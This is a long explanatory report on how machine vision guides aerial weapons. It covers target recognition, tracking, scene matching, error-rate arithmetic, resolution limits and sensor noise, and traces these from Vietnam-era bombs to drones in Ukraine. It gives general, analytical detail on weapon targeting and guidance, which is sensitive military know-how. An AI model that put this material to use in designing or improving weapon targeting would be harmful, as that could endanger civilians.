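# The reliability of machine vision in autonomous aerial weapons

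## What does the vision system of an aerial weapon do, and what would make it reliable?

Some drones and missiles carry a camera or another sensor, and software that interprets its data. Depending on the weapon, this software helps it navigate, track a target, or choose one. Armed forces have worked for decades on automatic target recognition (ATR), the use of computers to detect and classify targets in sensor data. Small, cheap chips can now run such software on a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching its video feed. In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI software, in a year when the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think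 tank.

Much of the appeal of a vision system is that the weapon can operate without a radio link. An ordinary drone needs a continuous connection to its pilot, which jamming, hills or distance can break. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from mid-2026, explains that most drones then crash or drift off course. Onboard software can take over some of the pilot's work, but whether it does so well enough depends on which part it takes over.

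### From picture to steering

Take a drone with a daylight camera, flying towards a road beside a wood where one armoured vehicle stands among parked lorries.

The camera forms an image, which the software receives as a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each point. A small patch of those numbers comes from the armoured vehicle. The rest comes from trees, tarmac and lorries, which engineers call clutter because they are not targets but can produce similar signals. Noise is random variation in the data that does not come from the scene. In *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, a 1993 introduction from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Dudgeon and Lacoss observe that clutter tends to dominate the picture because targets are rare compared with their surroundings.

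The next component is the recogniser, software that marks out regions of the sensor data that may contain an object and gives each a class and a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.83". Dudgeon and Lacoss describe a pipeline in which a quick, crude test discards most of the image, and slower, more specific tests then examine what remains. Although the first test is simple, it often needs the most computing power because it has to cover the whole image. Most recognisers today are deep neural networks, programs that derive their rules from large numbers of example images, and their scores come without an explanation.

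A class label can be more or less specific. Detection means establishing that something is there, recognition that it is a vehicle of some class, and identification that it is a particular type. Dudgeon and Lacoss already complained that these terms were used inconsistently, and it is still worth asking which level a manufacturer means when it advertises a drone that "identifies" tanks.

The recogniser then reports a target if the score is above a threshold, and reports nothing otherwise. People set the threshold, normally before the flight, and in doing so they judge which kind of mistake is worse.

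Once there is a target, a tracker follows it from frame to frame by predicting where it should appear next and searching there for the best match. The tracker will follow any patch of the picture that a person or a recogniser has marked, whatever the object is, and if the armoured vehicle passes behind a lorry, the tracker may start following the lorry instead. Guidance then converts the target's position in the picture into steering commands, and the cycle repeats with the next frame.

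Other sensors can replace or supplement the daylight camera, which captures fine detail inexpensively but needs light and clear air. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night, but a tank can look brighter or darker than its background depending on which is warmer. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and combines the echoes received along the flight path into an image. It works in darkness and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs. Laser ranging measures distance by timing reflected light, and a scanning version, laser radar, can produce an image that includes the distance to every point.

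### Where a person can step in

Before launch, somebody decides where the weapon goes and what it looks for. Once the recogniser has marked objects in the video, an operator can choose among them or confirm one. The operator may still be able to call off the attack during the approach. Military writers classify these arrangements by the human's role in the cycle. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or confirmed the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody confirms or supervises the attack.

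Supervision from on the loop is demanding. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists three requirements: the operator must know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a working means of doing so. Even then, people tend to trust the machine too much (automation bias), and supervised air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off. A drone's operator intervenes through the radio link, and armed forces want the software largely because the enemy jams that link. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes drones that complete their mission after jamming has cut off the operator. With such drones, any human choice has to come before the link fails.

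### Three functions that share a name

People use "AI drone" for at least three different things.

Visual navigation software works out the aircraft's position by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored images. The aircraft can then do without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s. The software doesn't need to distinguish a tank from a tractor for this task, but to be reliable it must keep the position error small and never mistake one stretch of countryside for another.

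Terminal guidance is automatic steering in the last part of the flight, towards a target that a person has usually already chosen. In the Ukrainian systems that Breaking Defense (2025) described, a human selects the target and the drone then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres alone. The tracker must stay on the same object until the end. CSIS's study of Ukraine estimates that "autonomous navigation", which in its usage includes the final approach, raised the share of strikes that succeed from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The estimate rests on interviews with officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, so the exact figures deserve some caution. An improvement is plausible, though, because a drone that no longer needs its link to the operator in the final seconds survives jamming that would have defeated it. CSIS also reports that precision is modest, with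 Ukrainian forces expecting a strike within a "reasonable radius" and not on a specific point of the target. The success rates don't measure whether the software could have picked the right target, because a person had done that.

A recogniser can assist the operator without replacing them. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a public briefing, describes target recognition in FPV drones as a way to help operators recognise objects and lock on. CSIS's study of Ukraine gives the range for this as typically about 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and 2 km in the best conditions. A wrong label does far more harm if the operator has stopped checking than if they notice it.

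In autonomous target selection, the weapon chooses which object to attack after launch, and no person confirms the choice. The recogniser has to detect real targets and reject everything else the weapon flies over, including types of object missing from its training images. This is much harder than tracking a vehicle that a pilot has selected.

Moving from one function to another can take little engineering, however. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that one chip can run the recognition software and another the software that flies the drone, and together they could find a target and strike it. Ukrainian forces did not permit this because the software still made too many mistakes. In one case, GZERO Media reported, it had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the error concluded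 they could not delegate the decision to the software.

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone went further, choosing and striking its own target using a map that people had drawn. It is less clear how far such weapons have reached the battlefield. CSIS writes in the 2026 paper that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, though Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it writes that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

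Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which has no agreed definition. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC uses a similar test and does not distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" weapons. The 2026 CSIS paper proposes extending the American definition to software that directs many weapons at once. Ukraine has no official definition, and people there often say "autonomous" when they mean "unmanned". At the United Nations talks on these weapons, governments have argued over whether the definition should include the word "lethal", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Bareis and Bächle find in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that it is often unclear which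 technologies the term refers to.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on machine vision. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 49 existing systems that meet the definition. Such systems include air defences that fire at anything approaching with the right speed and trajectory, without using a camera. An FPV drone with a modern neural network on board does not meet the definition if its pilot picks the target.

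### Counting right and wrong answers

When a recogniser classifies an object, the result is one of four outcomes. It can report a real target (a hit, which here means a correct detection, not a weapon strike), fail to report a real target (a miss), report a target where there is none (a false alarm), or correctly report nothing (a correct rejection). Suppose a drone's recogniser examines 1,050 vehicles, of which 50 are targets. The counts below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

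| | Recogniser reports a target | Recogniser reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 targets | 45 hits | 5 misses |
| 1,000 other vehicles | 50 false alarms | 950 correct rejections |

Suppose a recogniser examines 50 real targets and 1,000 other vehicles, and reports 45 of the targets and 50 of the other vehicles as targets. Its detection rate, the share of real targets that it reports, is 90 per cent. Its false alarm rate, the share of other objects that it wrongly reports, is 5 per cent. (Engineers often give false alarms per square kilometre searched instead, because an empty field has no definite number of non-targets.) Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 45 of 95, or 47 per cent. More than half of its reports are therefore wrong, despite the high detection rate and low false alarm rate.

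Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are targets. If half the vehicles in a column were targets, the same recogniser would have a precision of about 95 per cent.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter setting might cut false alarms to 10 and hits to 35, which raises precision to 78 per cent but leaves three in ten targets undetected. Designers of self-driving cars face the same trade-off. The ICRC cites cars that braked hard for nonexistent hazards, and a fatal accident in 2018 in which the system failed to identify a pedestrian and did not brake.

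Overall accuracy, the figure that advertisements tend to quote, is the number of hits and correct rejections divided by the total number of cases. In the table, it is 995 out of 1,050, or 94.8 per cent. A recogniser that never reported anything would score higher, at 95.2 per cent.

### Reliability and predictability

Even a weapon that does well on better measures than accuracy can be unpredictable. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails to work as intended, from predictability, which is knowledge of how it will behave in a particular circumstance, including the effects that follow. Its example is the anti-personnel landmine. A good one is highly reliable because it explodes every time something heavy enough presses on it, and its mechanism is well understood, but whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it or when. Similarly, a loitering weapon that circles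 until it detects a certain type of radar signal and then dives at the source may work faultlessly every time, but the user still does not know which radar it will strike or who will be nearby.

People at least understand the mechanism of those weapons. They understand a recogniser built on machine learning less well, because neither its developer nor its user knows exactly what it has learned from its training examples.

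A single accuracy figure is not enough to establish a weapon's reliability, because it measures individual judgements, while a weapon makes many of them in one flight and can also fail at every other stage of the process. If a drone has the 5 per cent false alarm rate from the table and passes 20 civilian vehicles before it reaches anything military, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. A weapon that attacks the first thing its recogniser reports would therefore target a civilian vehicle on most such flights.

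Predictability matters because the errors are probably not independent. The 50 false alarms might be scattered at random over all kinds of vehicle, or all 50 might be farm machines of one shape. In the second case, the recogniser does well on a motorway but fails every time one of those machines appears on a farm track. Both cases produce the same table and the same accuracy. A commander deciding whether to launch over farmland needs to know which case applies in the season, light and surroundings of that day, which may differ from those in the test images (a problem known as distribution shift).

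Operators can make an autonomous weapon somewhat more predictable without changing its software. The ICRC points out that limits on the task, the area, the length of time and the kind of environment all make the consequences of using such a system easier to foresee. The effects of a drone that may attack only within a few square kilometres of open sea, for half an hour, are far easier to predict than those of one searching a town, even if both use the same recogniser with the same error rates.

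## How did aerial weapons come to find targets with their own sensors?

The first aerial weapons that steered by their own sensors detected something simple, such as an edge between light and dark, a hot spot or a radio signal. They could not recognise a target, so their users had to find situations in which only the target would produce what the sensor detected. Engineers were already trying to build more capable machines. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a report of the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, dates devices for locating one image inside another to at least the early 1960s. Forty years later, the board could name only a few recognition systems in service, and each did one narrow job.

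### Following a patch of contrast

The Walleye was an American glide bomb with a television camera in its nose. The pilot watched the camera's picture, locked the bomb onto the target and released it. The bomb then kept comparing the locked image with the current one and corrected its own course, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's fact sheet *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye I*. A Navy pilot first used one in combat on 19 May 1967. HistoryNet reports that he scored a direct hit on Hanoi's main power plant.

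A contrast tracker follows a boundary in brightness. Suppose four neighbouring image points near the aim point have brightness values of 40, 40, 200 and 200. The boundary lies between the second and third points. If the values in the next frame are 40, 40, 40 and 200, the boundary has moved one point to the right, and the bomb steers to follow it. This works as long as the target has a sharp outline and nothing close by has a similar one.

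A large pale building in clear air met both conditions, but many targets in Vietnam did not. *Smart Weapons*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports excellent results in the Air Force's first combat tests, which took place in good visibility against lightly defended, high-contrast targets. Results were poorer in harder conditions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that weather often kept the $35,000 bomb from working.

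Too much contrast also caused trouble. A Navy pilot's memoir on the website Rolling Thunder Remembered describes the Focus, an experimental missile with a contrast-seeking head. The pilot's squadron had fired five at targets along the roads south of Hanoi, mostly without success, because roads through jungle and river delta contain too many boundaries between light and dark. The squadron later planned to lock a missile onto a truck's headlights at night, when the landscape would contain little other contrast.

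Television-guided bombs had trouble distinguishing the target, and the Air Force began testing laser-guided weapons in 1968, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *USAF Target Designators and Precision Guided Munitions*. With laser guidance, a person shines a laser on the target and the bomb steers towards the reflected spot. The seeker only has to find the spot, because the person has already recognised the target.

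### Targets that give themselves away

Heat-seeking missiles use energy that the target itself emits. The American Sidewinder, which entered service in 1956 for use against aircraft, had a single infrared detector behind a spinning, patterned disc. The disc chopped the radiation from a small hot source into pulses, and the timing of the pulses gave the source's direction. The missile formed no image and relied on the strongest small source in view being a jet engine, which was usually true against a cold sky if the pilot fired from behind the target. But the sun is a much stronger source, and aircrews learned to drop flares that burned hotter than their engines.

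Licata's NATO lecture, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Beyond the Year 2000*, explains why such a crude method can work. If the target is the brightest thing in view, a single threshold is enough to find it. Otherwise, a target that fills only one image point has no shape to examine, so the designer has to rely on movement, flickering or a distinctive pattern of several points, such as a convoy on a road. Licata calls recognizing single-point targets in many ways the hardest recognition problem, although radar-guided anti-ship missiles had coped with it for years. A tank on land is harder to pick out than a ship on open water because far more of the things around it can be mistaken for a target, and it may not even be hotter than the ground.

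Radar-homing weapons find their targets by detecting radio signals. The Shrike, an American missile of the Vietnam War, locked onto the emissions of the radars at anti-aircraft missile sites. If the crew switched the radar off, the missile had no signal to follow. Israel's Harpy, a loitering drone from the late 1980s, can wait for hours until it receives a signal that matches one on its stored list. A crew can still protect its radar by leaving it off, but then the air defence can't use it to detect aircraft, which may help the attacker as much as destroying the radar would.

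Harpy selected its own targets decades before any weapon could do so reliably with a camera, because radar signals are much easier to tell apart than pictures. A radar transmits on particular frequencies and in a regular rhythm, and little in nature resembles its signal. But matching a signal identifies only the type of radar, not whose it is or who is nearby.

### Matching the ground to a map

Cruise missile designers had a different problem. They knew where the target was, but the missile had to determine its own position. A Tomahawk estimates its position from its own measured movements, and the error grows as it flies. One correction, terrain contour matching (TERCOM), uses a radar altimeter to measure the rise and fall of the ground and looks for the same profile on a stored map. TERCOM needs distinctive terrain, because one stretch of a plain has much the same profile as another. Another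 correction, DSMAC, uses a camera and gives a more precise position. *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)* (Carr and Sobek, 1980) describes it in outline.

Irani and Christ, two of its engineers, explain the method in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*. Weeks or months before the flight, planners choose a place on the route and get a reconnaissance photograph of it. Software lowers the resolution, subtracts the average brightness around each point, and records only whether the point is brighter (1) or darker (0) than its surroundings. In flight, the missile processes its own camera picture the same way. At night, it lights the ground with a strobe.

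These steps discard much of the picture, but most of what they remove is unhelpful. Subtracting the local average removes differences in overall brightness between the two days, and reducing the picture to ones and zeros removes differences in contrast. Fine detail changes over the months and rarely contributes to a match. Lower resolution also saves a great deal of computing, because the work grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so doubling the resolution would take 16 times as much work.

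The computer then lays the camera frame over every possible position on the map and counts the points that agree. Here is a toy version, with a map of five by five points and a frame of three by three:

```
Map            Frame        Matches (out of 9)

1 0 0 1 1      1 1 0        4 1 5
0 1 1 0 1      1 0 1        4 8 3
1 1 0 0 0      0 1 1        6 5 3
0 0 1 1 0
1 0 1 0 1
```

Each number in the results is the number of matches when the frame covers that part of the map, so the 4 in the top left is for the top left corner. Two unrelated patterns of ones and zeros agree at about half their points by chance, which here means four or five. The centre position has 8 matches, so the missile calculates that it is over the centre of the map. This is correct even though one point (the last in the frame's middle row) differs from the map, perhaps because of a new shadow.

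If the first point in the frame's middle row also changes, from 1 to 0, the centre falls to 7 matches and the bottom left position rises from 6 to 7. The picture then fits both places equally well, so the count can't be used to tell which is right.

Real frames contain far more points, so chance ties are much less likely. But a single wrong match could still give the missile a badly wrong position, so DSMAC took several frames. An early version found the best position for each of three frames and accepted the result only if at least two of those positions were consistent with the missile's known motion. A later version shifted the grids of match counts to allow for that motion and added them. Suppose the true position scores only 6 out of 9 in each of four frames, and a different wrong position beats it with 7 each time. The true position totals 24, while a wrong position that scored 7 once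 and the chance level of 4.5 in the other three frames totals about 20.5. Irani and Christ report that the later version could find the correct position even when no single frame revealed it.

Adding frames only helps with errors that vary from frame to frame. If the scene has changed since the map was made, every frame differs from the map in the same way. In test flights over one scene, some points were the opposite of the map every time. The engineers judged that a map of a leafy town made from summer photographs was unlikely to work in winter. Shadows could cause even more trouble, because a shadow that moves to the other side of a building tends to shift the best match with it.

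People on the ground dealt with most of this before launch. Analysts picked suitable scenes, measured how much of each was in shadow, forecast the chance of a correct match and decided how long the map would remain usable. They periodically compared the map with new photographs. For one scene, the planning model predicted that errors in viewing geometry would cause the loss of 2 per cent of the matches, but the measured loss averaged 8 per cent. Planners used the scene-matching system for the strikes on Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. It worked with 1970s electronics partly because of this preparation and partly because scene matching does not require the software to recognise objects.

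### Comparing shapes with stored models

To find a tank, a weapon needs a description of the tank itself, because tanks move and a stored photograph of the ground is little use. Designers tried to supply that description with templates, which are stored patterns of what the target should look like to the sensor.

By 2000, Licata told his NATO audience, some researchers considered this solved for large buildings and bridges. A building consists mostly of straight edges, so a pattern of edges describes it well, and satellite positioning gives the direction from which the missile will view it. Vehicles are harder to recognise because they can face any way, turn their turrets and park under trees, and because they are small. Licata illustrated the problem of size by sliding square templates over an image of 256 by 256 points, each 1 or 0 at random. A solid block of three by three ones appears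 by chance about 126 times in such an image, and a block of four by four about once. Licata could not separate the real square from the best accidental match until the square measured at least six by six points.

Millimetre-wave radar, which uses shorter wavelengths than most other radars, gives finer detail and works through smoke and dust. The US Army fitted one with a recognition function to its Apache Longbow helicopter after more than ten years of development, according to Dougherty. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service from 2005, carries a millimetre-wave radar in its nose. In its original mode, the missile searches an area that the crew has set, compares the echoes with stored signatures of armoured vehicles, and attacks a match. Its designers had planned for a war in which columns of Soviet tanks would cross open country and anything tank-like in the right area would be hostile.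 The mode was much less suitable in Afghanistan, where British crews had to strike one particular vehicle and spare the others around it. The Royal Air Force therefore bought a version with an added laser seeker, so that a person could mark the target.

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which Lockheed Martin developed for the US Air Force, was a small jet-powered munition designed to attack without a person confirming the target. It would search the ground with laser radar and compare the three-dimensional shapes it measured with stored models. Laser radar measures shape directly, so a tank's temperature matters much less. In 2005 Dougherty judged that recognition with such sensors was "showing promise". But Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, pointed out that they need a lot of power, have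 a limited range and are not useful for searching, although LOCAAS was designed to search with one. The Air Force cancelled LOCAAS before it entered service.

### Why good test results did not become weapons

*Automatic Target Recognition*, Bhanu's 1986 survey of 25 years of work, found good classification results on very limited sets of images, but high false alarm rates in practice.

Most recognisers of the time cleaned up a thermal image, looked for spots that contrasted with their surroundings, cut out the outline of each one, and calculated features of the outline, such as measures of its shape. They then compared those numbers with stored examples. People had chosen every feature. A mistake in an early step spoiled all the later ones. If only half a tank was warm, for instance, the software might cut out just that half and measure the wrong shape. Bhanu also blamed errors on clutter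 with the same shape as the targets, partly hidden targets, and targets that looked different from one occasion to the next. The test sets were tiny by later standards. One comparison of methods for cutting out targets used 51 images.

Bhanu hoped that software could use context as people do. In one example, a detector had marked many spots in an image, and the rule that vehicles stand along the roadside picked out the three real targets. Bhanu wanted to build many such rules into expert systems, programs that reason from knowledge people have written down. These rules might well reduce false alarms, but each adds an assumption about the scene, and the roadside rule fails when a tank is in the middle of a field.

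Early trackers often lost the target in clutter and had great difficulty finding it again. By the mid-1980s engineers were combining several methods, so that a tracker could switch from contrast tracking to correlation tracking when its confidence fell. It could also predict where a hidden target would reappear, provided the target kept its speed.

By 1993 the field had more methods, but still none was clearly best. Dudgeon and Lacoss compared the main ones in an overview that year. Statistical detection theory could yield the best possible test for a target, but only if engineers had accurate statistics for both targets and clutter, which they seldom had. Matching against templates or lists of features was the most mature approach. Model-based methods looked for parts in the right arrangement, such as a gun, a turret and a hull, so they might work better when a vehicle was partly hidden.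 Neural networks could learn useful differences from examples, but they had to learn the whole range of targets and backgrounds from limited training data. Dudgeon and Lacoss expected the best systems to combine several techniques, and every technique needed enormous amounts of data for development and testing.

Licata also blamed the researchers' habits, saying that an expert would develop a favourite algorithm and test it on artificial images, then on recordings from an airborne sensor. If the results looked good, the government tested the system, which usually led to a request to change the algorithm and start again. Recent tests in realistic settings had not borne out the developers' claims. Licata also objected to treating the recogniser as a separate box that could be attached to any sensor. For the weapon to find its target, the target must be of a kind the software was built to recognise,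 the sensor must deliver a good enough image, the planning data must still be current, and the user must operate the system correctly. Licata multiplied the probabilities of these four conditions, but admitted that nobody had proved this was valid. If each is 90 per cent, the calculation gives the weapon a 66 per cent chance of success.

The Scientific Advisory Board found the same problem in a programme that changed its sensor between development and production. The recogniser performed worse after the change because engineers had collected its expensive library of target signatures with the old sensor.

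The board's main objection to autonomous weapons in 2005 was again the false alarm rate, along with too low a probability of correct identification. The number of false alarms depends on how much ground the software searches. At one per ten square kilometres, a search of 1,000 square kilometres produces about 100, while a search of a tenth of a square kilometre around a known target usually produces none. The board therefore thought terminal guidance entirely feasible, even though it found recognition "not yet ready" for fully autonomous weapons. The systems already in service (scene matching, the Longbow radar and some methods for identifying aircraft) all had limited objectives, and their developers had improved them over many cycles. For all other uses, the board wanted recognition to assist human judgement, not replace it.

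In 2011 Ratches, who had recently retired as chief scientist of the US Army's night vision laboratory, was even more pessimistic, judging performance "largely deficient" against military requirements. Recognisers based on shape were useful in low to medium clutter. They did somewhat better from the air than from the ground, because a vehicle seen from above has a simpler outline that is harder to confuse with its surroundings, and because the aircraft's height is usually known, which helps the software estimate how large the target should appear. Software could also detect changes between two images of the same place with some success, and it could cut the time a person needed to find targets to about a tenth. In heavier clutter, the software raised so many false alarms that an operator might switch the system off. Ratches thought that fully automatic recognition might be unattainable, or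 at best a long way off.

Secrecy made matters worse because the military classified most images of its targets, and even most details of the sensors that took them. University researchers often had to develop algorithms using images of civilian vehicles on American highways. Artificial images were not an adequate substitute. In one comparison that Ratches cites, a recogniser detected about as many targets in artificial images as in real ones but had a very different false alarm rate, probably because the artificial backgrounds lacked the same confusing objects.

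### Features learned from examples

Ratches argued that sensors were already close to their physical limits and that any advance would have to come from new algorithms, which he expected universities to originate. A year later, in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in ImageNet, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

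Engineers chose the features for the older recognisers, but this network learns its own from examples. Multiplying the contrast tracker's readings of 40, 40 and 200 by −1, 0 and 1 and adding the results gives 160, while three equal readings give 0. The three multipliers, or weights, thus make a simple edge detector of the kind engineers used to write by hand. A deep network has millions of weights in many layers, and they start out random. During training, the computer compares the network's answer for each example with the correct label and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the early layers usually respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to more complicated things such as wheels, although nobody programmed the network to detect them.

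Neural networks were old by then, but the internet now supplied millions of photographs to train them, and graphics processors built for video games supplied the computing power. The photographs also eased the problem of secrecy, because a network that has learned to recognize edges and wheels from civilian images needs fewer military ones to learn to recognize tanks. The drawback is that nobody has written down what a trained network assumes about the scene, whereas Walleye's users knew that it needed contrast and DSMAC's analysts knew to worry about shadows.

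The US military's first big project with the new methods was for analysing images, not guiding weapons. The Scientific Advisory Board had found in 2005 that reconnaissance aircraft could already collect more images than analysts could examine, and that commanders therefore used only a small fraction of the sensors' capacity. Recognisers could not help because their false alarm rates on wide-area radar images were up to a hundred times too high. In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defence, Robert Work, set up Project Maven to apply commercial machine learning to this backlog, beginning with video from drones. The software marked objects such as vehicles and people for analysts to check. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse in response to protests by its employees.

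Licata predicted in 2000 that recognition software would be sold first in civilian products, which the armed forces would then adapt. The same thing happened with the hardware. HistoryNet credits the Walleye with the world's first solid-state television camera, which was advanced military technology in 1967. Half a century later, phone makers were buying far better cameras by the hundred million, along with small processors that could run a neural network, and makers of cheap drones could buy the same parts.

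A November 2026 investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN shows how much the hardware has shrunk. The scene-matching system in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses a unit weighing about 20 kg, with a processor of 1980s design. A computer the size of a credit card, with a clock about 60 times faster, can now do visual navigation, and Russian manufacturers have put a module of this kind into several types of drone. The size comparison is slightly unfair because the 20 kg covers a complete missile unit, while the small computer still needs a camera, a housing and power. Similar computers can handle terminal guidance, and more expensive civilian ones can run a recogniser.

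The investigators see no remaining technical obstacle to attacks without an operator, and say that even a 25 per cent error rate would hardly matter to the attacker because the weapons are so cheap and numerous. By contrast, the old reasoning about seekers was that a costly weapon had to be right nearly every time. For the attacker, an error may only waste a drone, but some of those drones will hit whatever the software mistook for a target.

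## What do distance, weather and sensor noise remove from the picture?

Small computers now on sale can run a capable recogniser, but the software can work only with the picture from the camera. Dudgeon and Lacoss pointed out that the quality of the sensor's information ultimately limits performance. A distant vehicle on a hazy evening may leave so faint a trace in the image that several quite different objects could have produced it.

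### Pixels across the target

To estimate how much detail a task needs, engineers still use measurements that John Johnson, a US Army night vision scientist, presented in 1958. Johnson had volunteers view scale models of military objects through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. He compared the models with patterns of dark and light bars to get a measure that would work for any object. For each task, he worked out how many line pairs (each a dark bar and a light bar) an observer had to be able to distinguish across the object.

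*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that observers have an even chance of detecting a target with 1.0 line pair, recognizing it with 4.0 and identifying it with 6.4. The margins were wide (plus or minus 1.5 for identification), and *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) gives 8 line pairs for identification.

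A digital camera needs at least two pixels to resolve each line pair. If each pixel covers an angle of one milliradian, which spans 1 m at a distance of 1,000 m, then the width in pixels of an object 2.4 m across is 2,400 divided by its distance in metres.

| Task | Line pairs | Pixels | Distance for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 2 | 1,200 m |
| Recognition | 4 | 8 | 300 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | 12.8 | about 190 m |

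Later US Army models added a formula for the odds at other distances, for an observer with unlimited time:

```
P = x^E / (1 + x^E),   where x = N / N50   and   E = 2.7 + 0.7x
```

N is the number of line pairs across the object, and N50 is the number that gives even odds of success. At half the distance in the table, N is twice N50 and the probability rises to about 94 per cent. At twice the distance, it falls to about 11 per cent. At 1,200 m, an observer has an even chance of noticing the object but only about a 2 per cent chance of recognising it.

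A drone approaching at 30 metres per second takes half a minute to get from 1,200 m to 300 m. For most of that time, its camera can show that something is there but not what it is. The recogniser may still assign the object a class, because most networks select from a fixed list of classes however few pixels the object covers.

Thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than daylight cameras, so distant targets often appear tiny in their images. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, describes such targets as dim, nearly shapeless and one to a few dozen pixels in size. It cites a definition under which a small target typically covers less than 9 by 9 pixels. The object in the example would meet this definition until the camera came within about 270 m.

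The distances in the table look more exact than they are. In a 1983 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, detection required 0.5 line pairs in low clutter and 2.5 in high clutter. For the example object, that change cuts the detection distance from 2,400 m to 480 m. The viewing angle and which part of the object the camera shows clearly also matter. In a 2003 test, observers found it harder to identify tanks without fuel drums and other giveaway parts.

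Johnson's method also considers only the finest bars an observer can distinguish. Two cameras can have the same limit even though one shows coarser detail in strong contrast and the other barely shows it. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) calls Johnson's criteria fundamentally flawed for this reason and proposes a measure that includes the coarser detail.

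All these criteria describe human observers, and they carry over only roughly to neural networks, which may rely on different features. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that a typical network needs a pedestrian to be about 20 pixels high in a thermal image. A standing person is roughly a third as wide as they are tall, so 20 pixels of height mean about seven of width, or between three and four line pairs. This is close to the four line pairs Johnson found for recognition, which is the level required to classify something as a pedestrian.

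Many recognisers also discard detail that the camera recorded, because they shrink the picture to reduce computation. Shrinking a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 reduces an object 8 pixels wide to 2, which takes it from Johnson's level for recognition to his level for detection.

Accuracy usually improves as the camera gets closer, but not always. *TDBench* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using simulated views from 5 to 150 m above the ground. Accuracy generally fell with height, but it was best at 10 m for cars and 15 m for lorries and buses, perhaps because a large vehicle directly below the camera fills too much of the picture.

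### Noise, speckle and compression

Even a good camera pointed at a motionless scene records slightly different numbers in every frame. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a pixel that receives 100 photons on average might receive 92 in one frame and 107 in the next. The typical variation is the square root of the average count N, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

```
N / √N = √N
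```

Cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio, from 10 with 100 photons to 5 with 25. The camera's electronics add further noise that does not shrink as the light fades, so it matters most in the dark.

To find an object, the recogniser must detect the difference between the object and its background. Suppose a background pixel collects 100 photons and an object pixel 150. The difference of 50 is five times the background noise of 10. At dusk, with a quarter of the light, the averages are 25 and 37.5, and the difference of 12.5 is only two and a half times the noise of 5. Averaging four pixels cuts the noise in half because random errors partly cancel, but a distant object covers few pixels to average.

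The US Army measured how much noise the older recognisers could tolerate. Ratches and colleagues describe laboratory tests of eight recognition systems on a 400-to-1 scale model landscape, where the experimenters could repeat the same scene exactly. They defined the signal as the difference between target and background. For all eight systems, the detection rate levelled off once the signal was about five times the noise. Below that ratio, the best systems' detection rates fell steeply. Some others kept detecting targets, but only because their lower thresholds let through many false alarms. The systems used very different methods, and the researchers had no theory to explain why their limits were so similar.

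Clutter reduced the highest detection rate by up to 40 per cent in tests of one system. Higher resolution did not always help in heavy clutter, because the software had trouble separating the target from adjacent objects. How much clutter a scene contains also depends on the target. The American desert is more cluttered in thermal images when the target is a man than when it is a car, because cacti look like men and very little looks like a car.

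In fairly low clutter, software detected 69 per cent of targets on average and human observers 68 per cent, but the software raised about 35 times as many false alarms. In identifying which of eight vehicle types a detected target was, the people were right 59 per cent of the time and the software 29 per cent. Modern networks tell vehicles apart far better than this hand-designed software did, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

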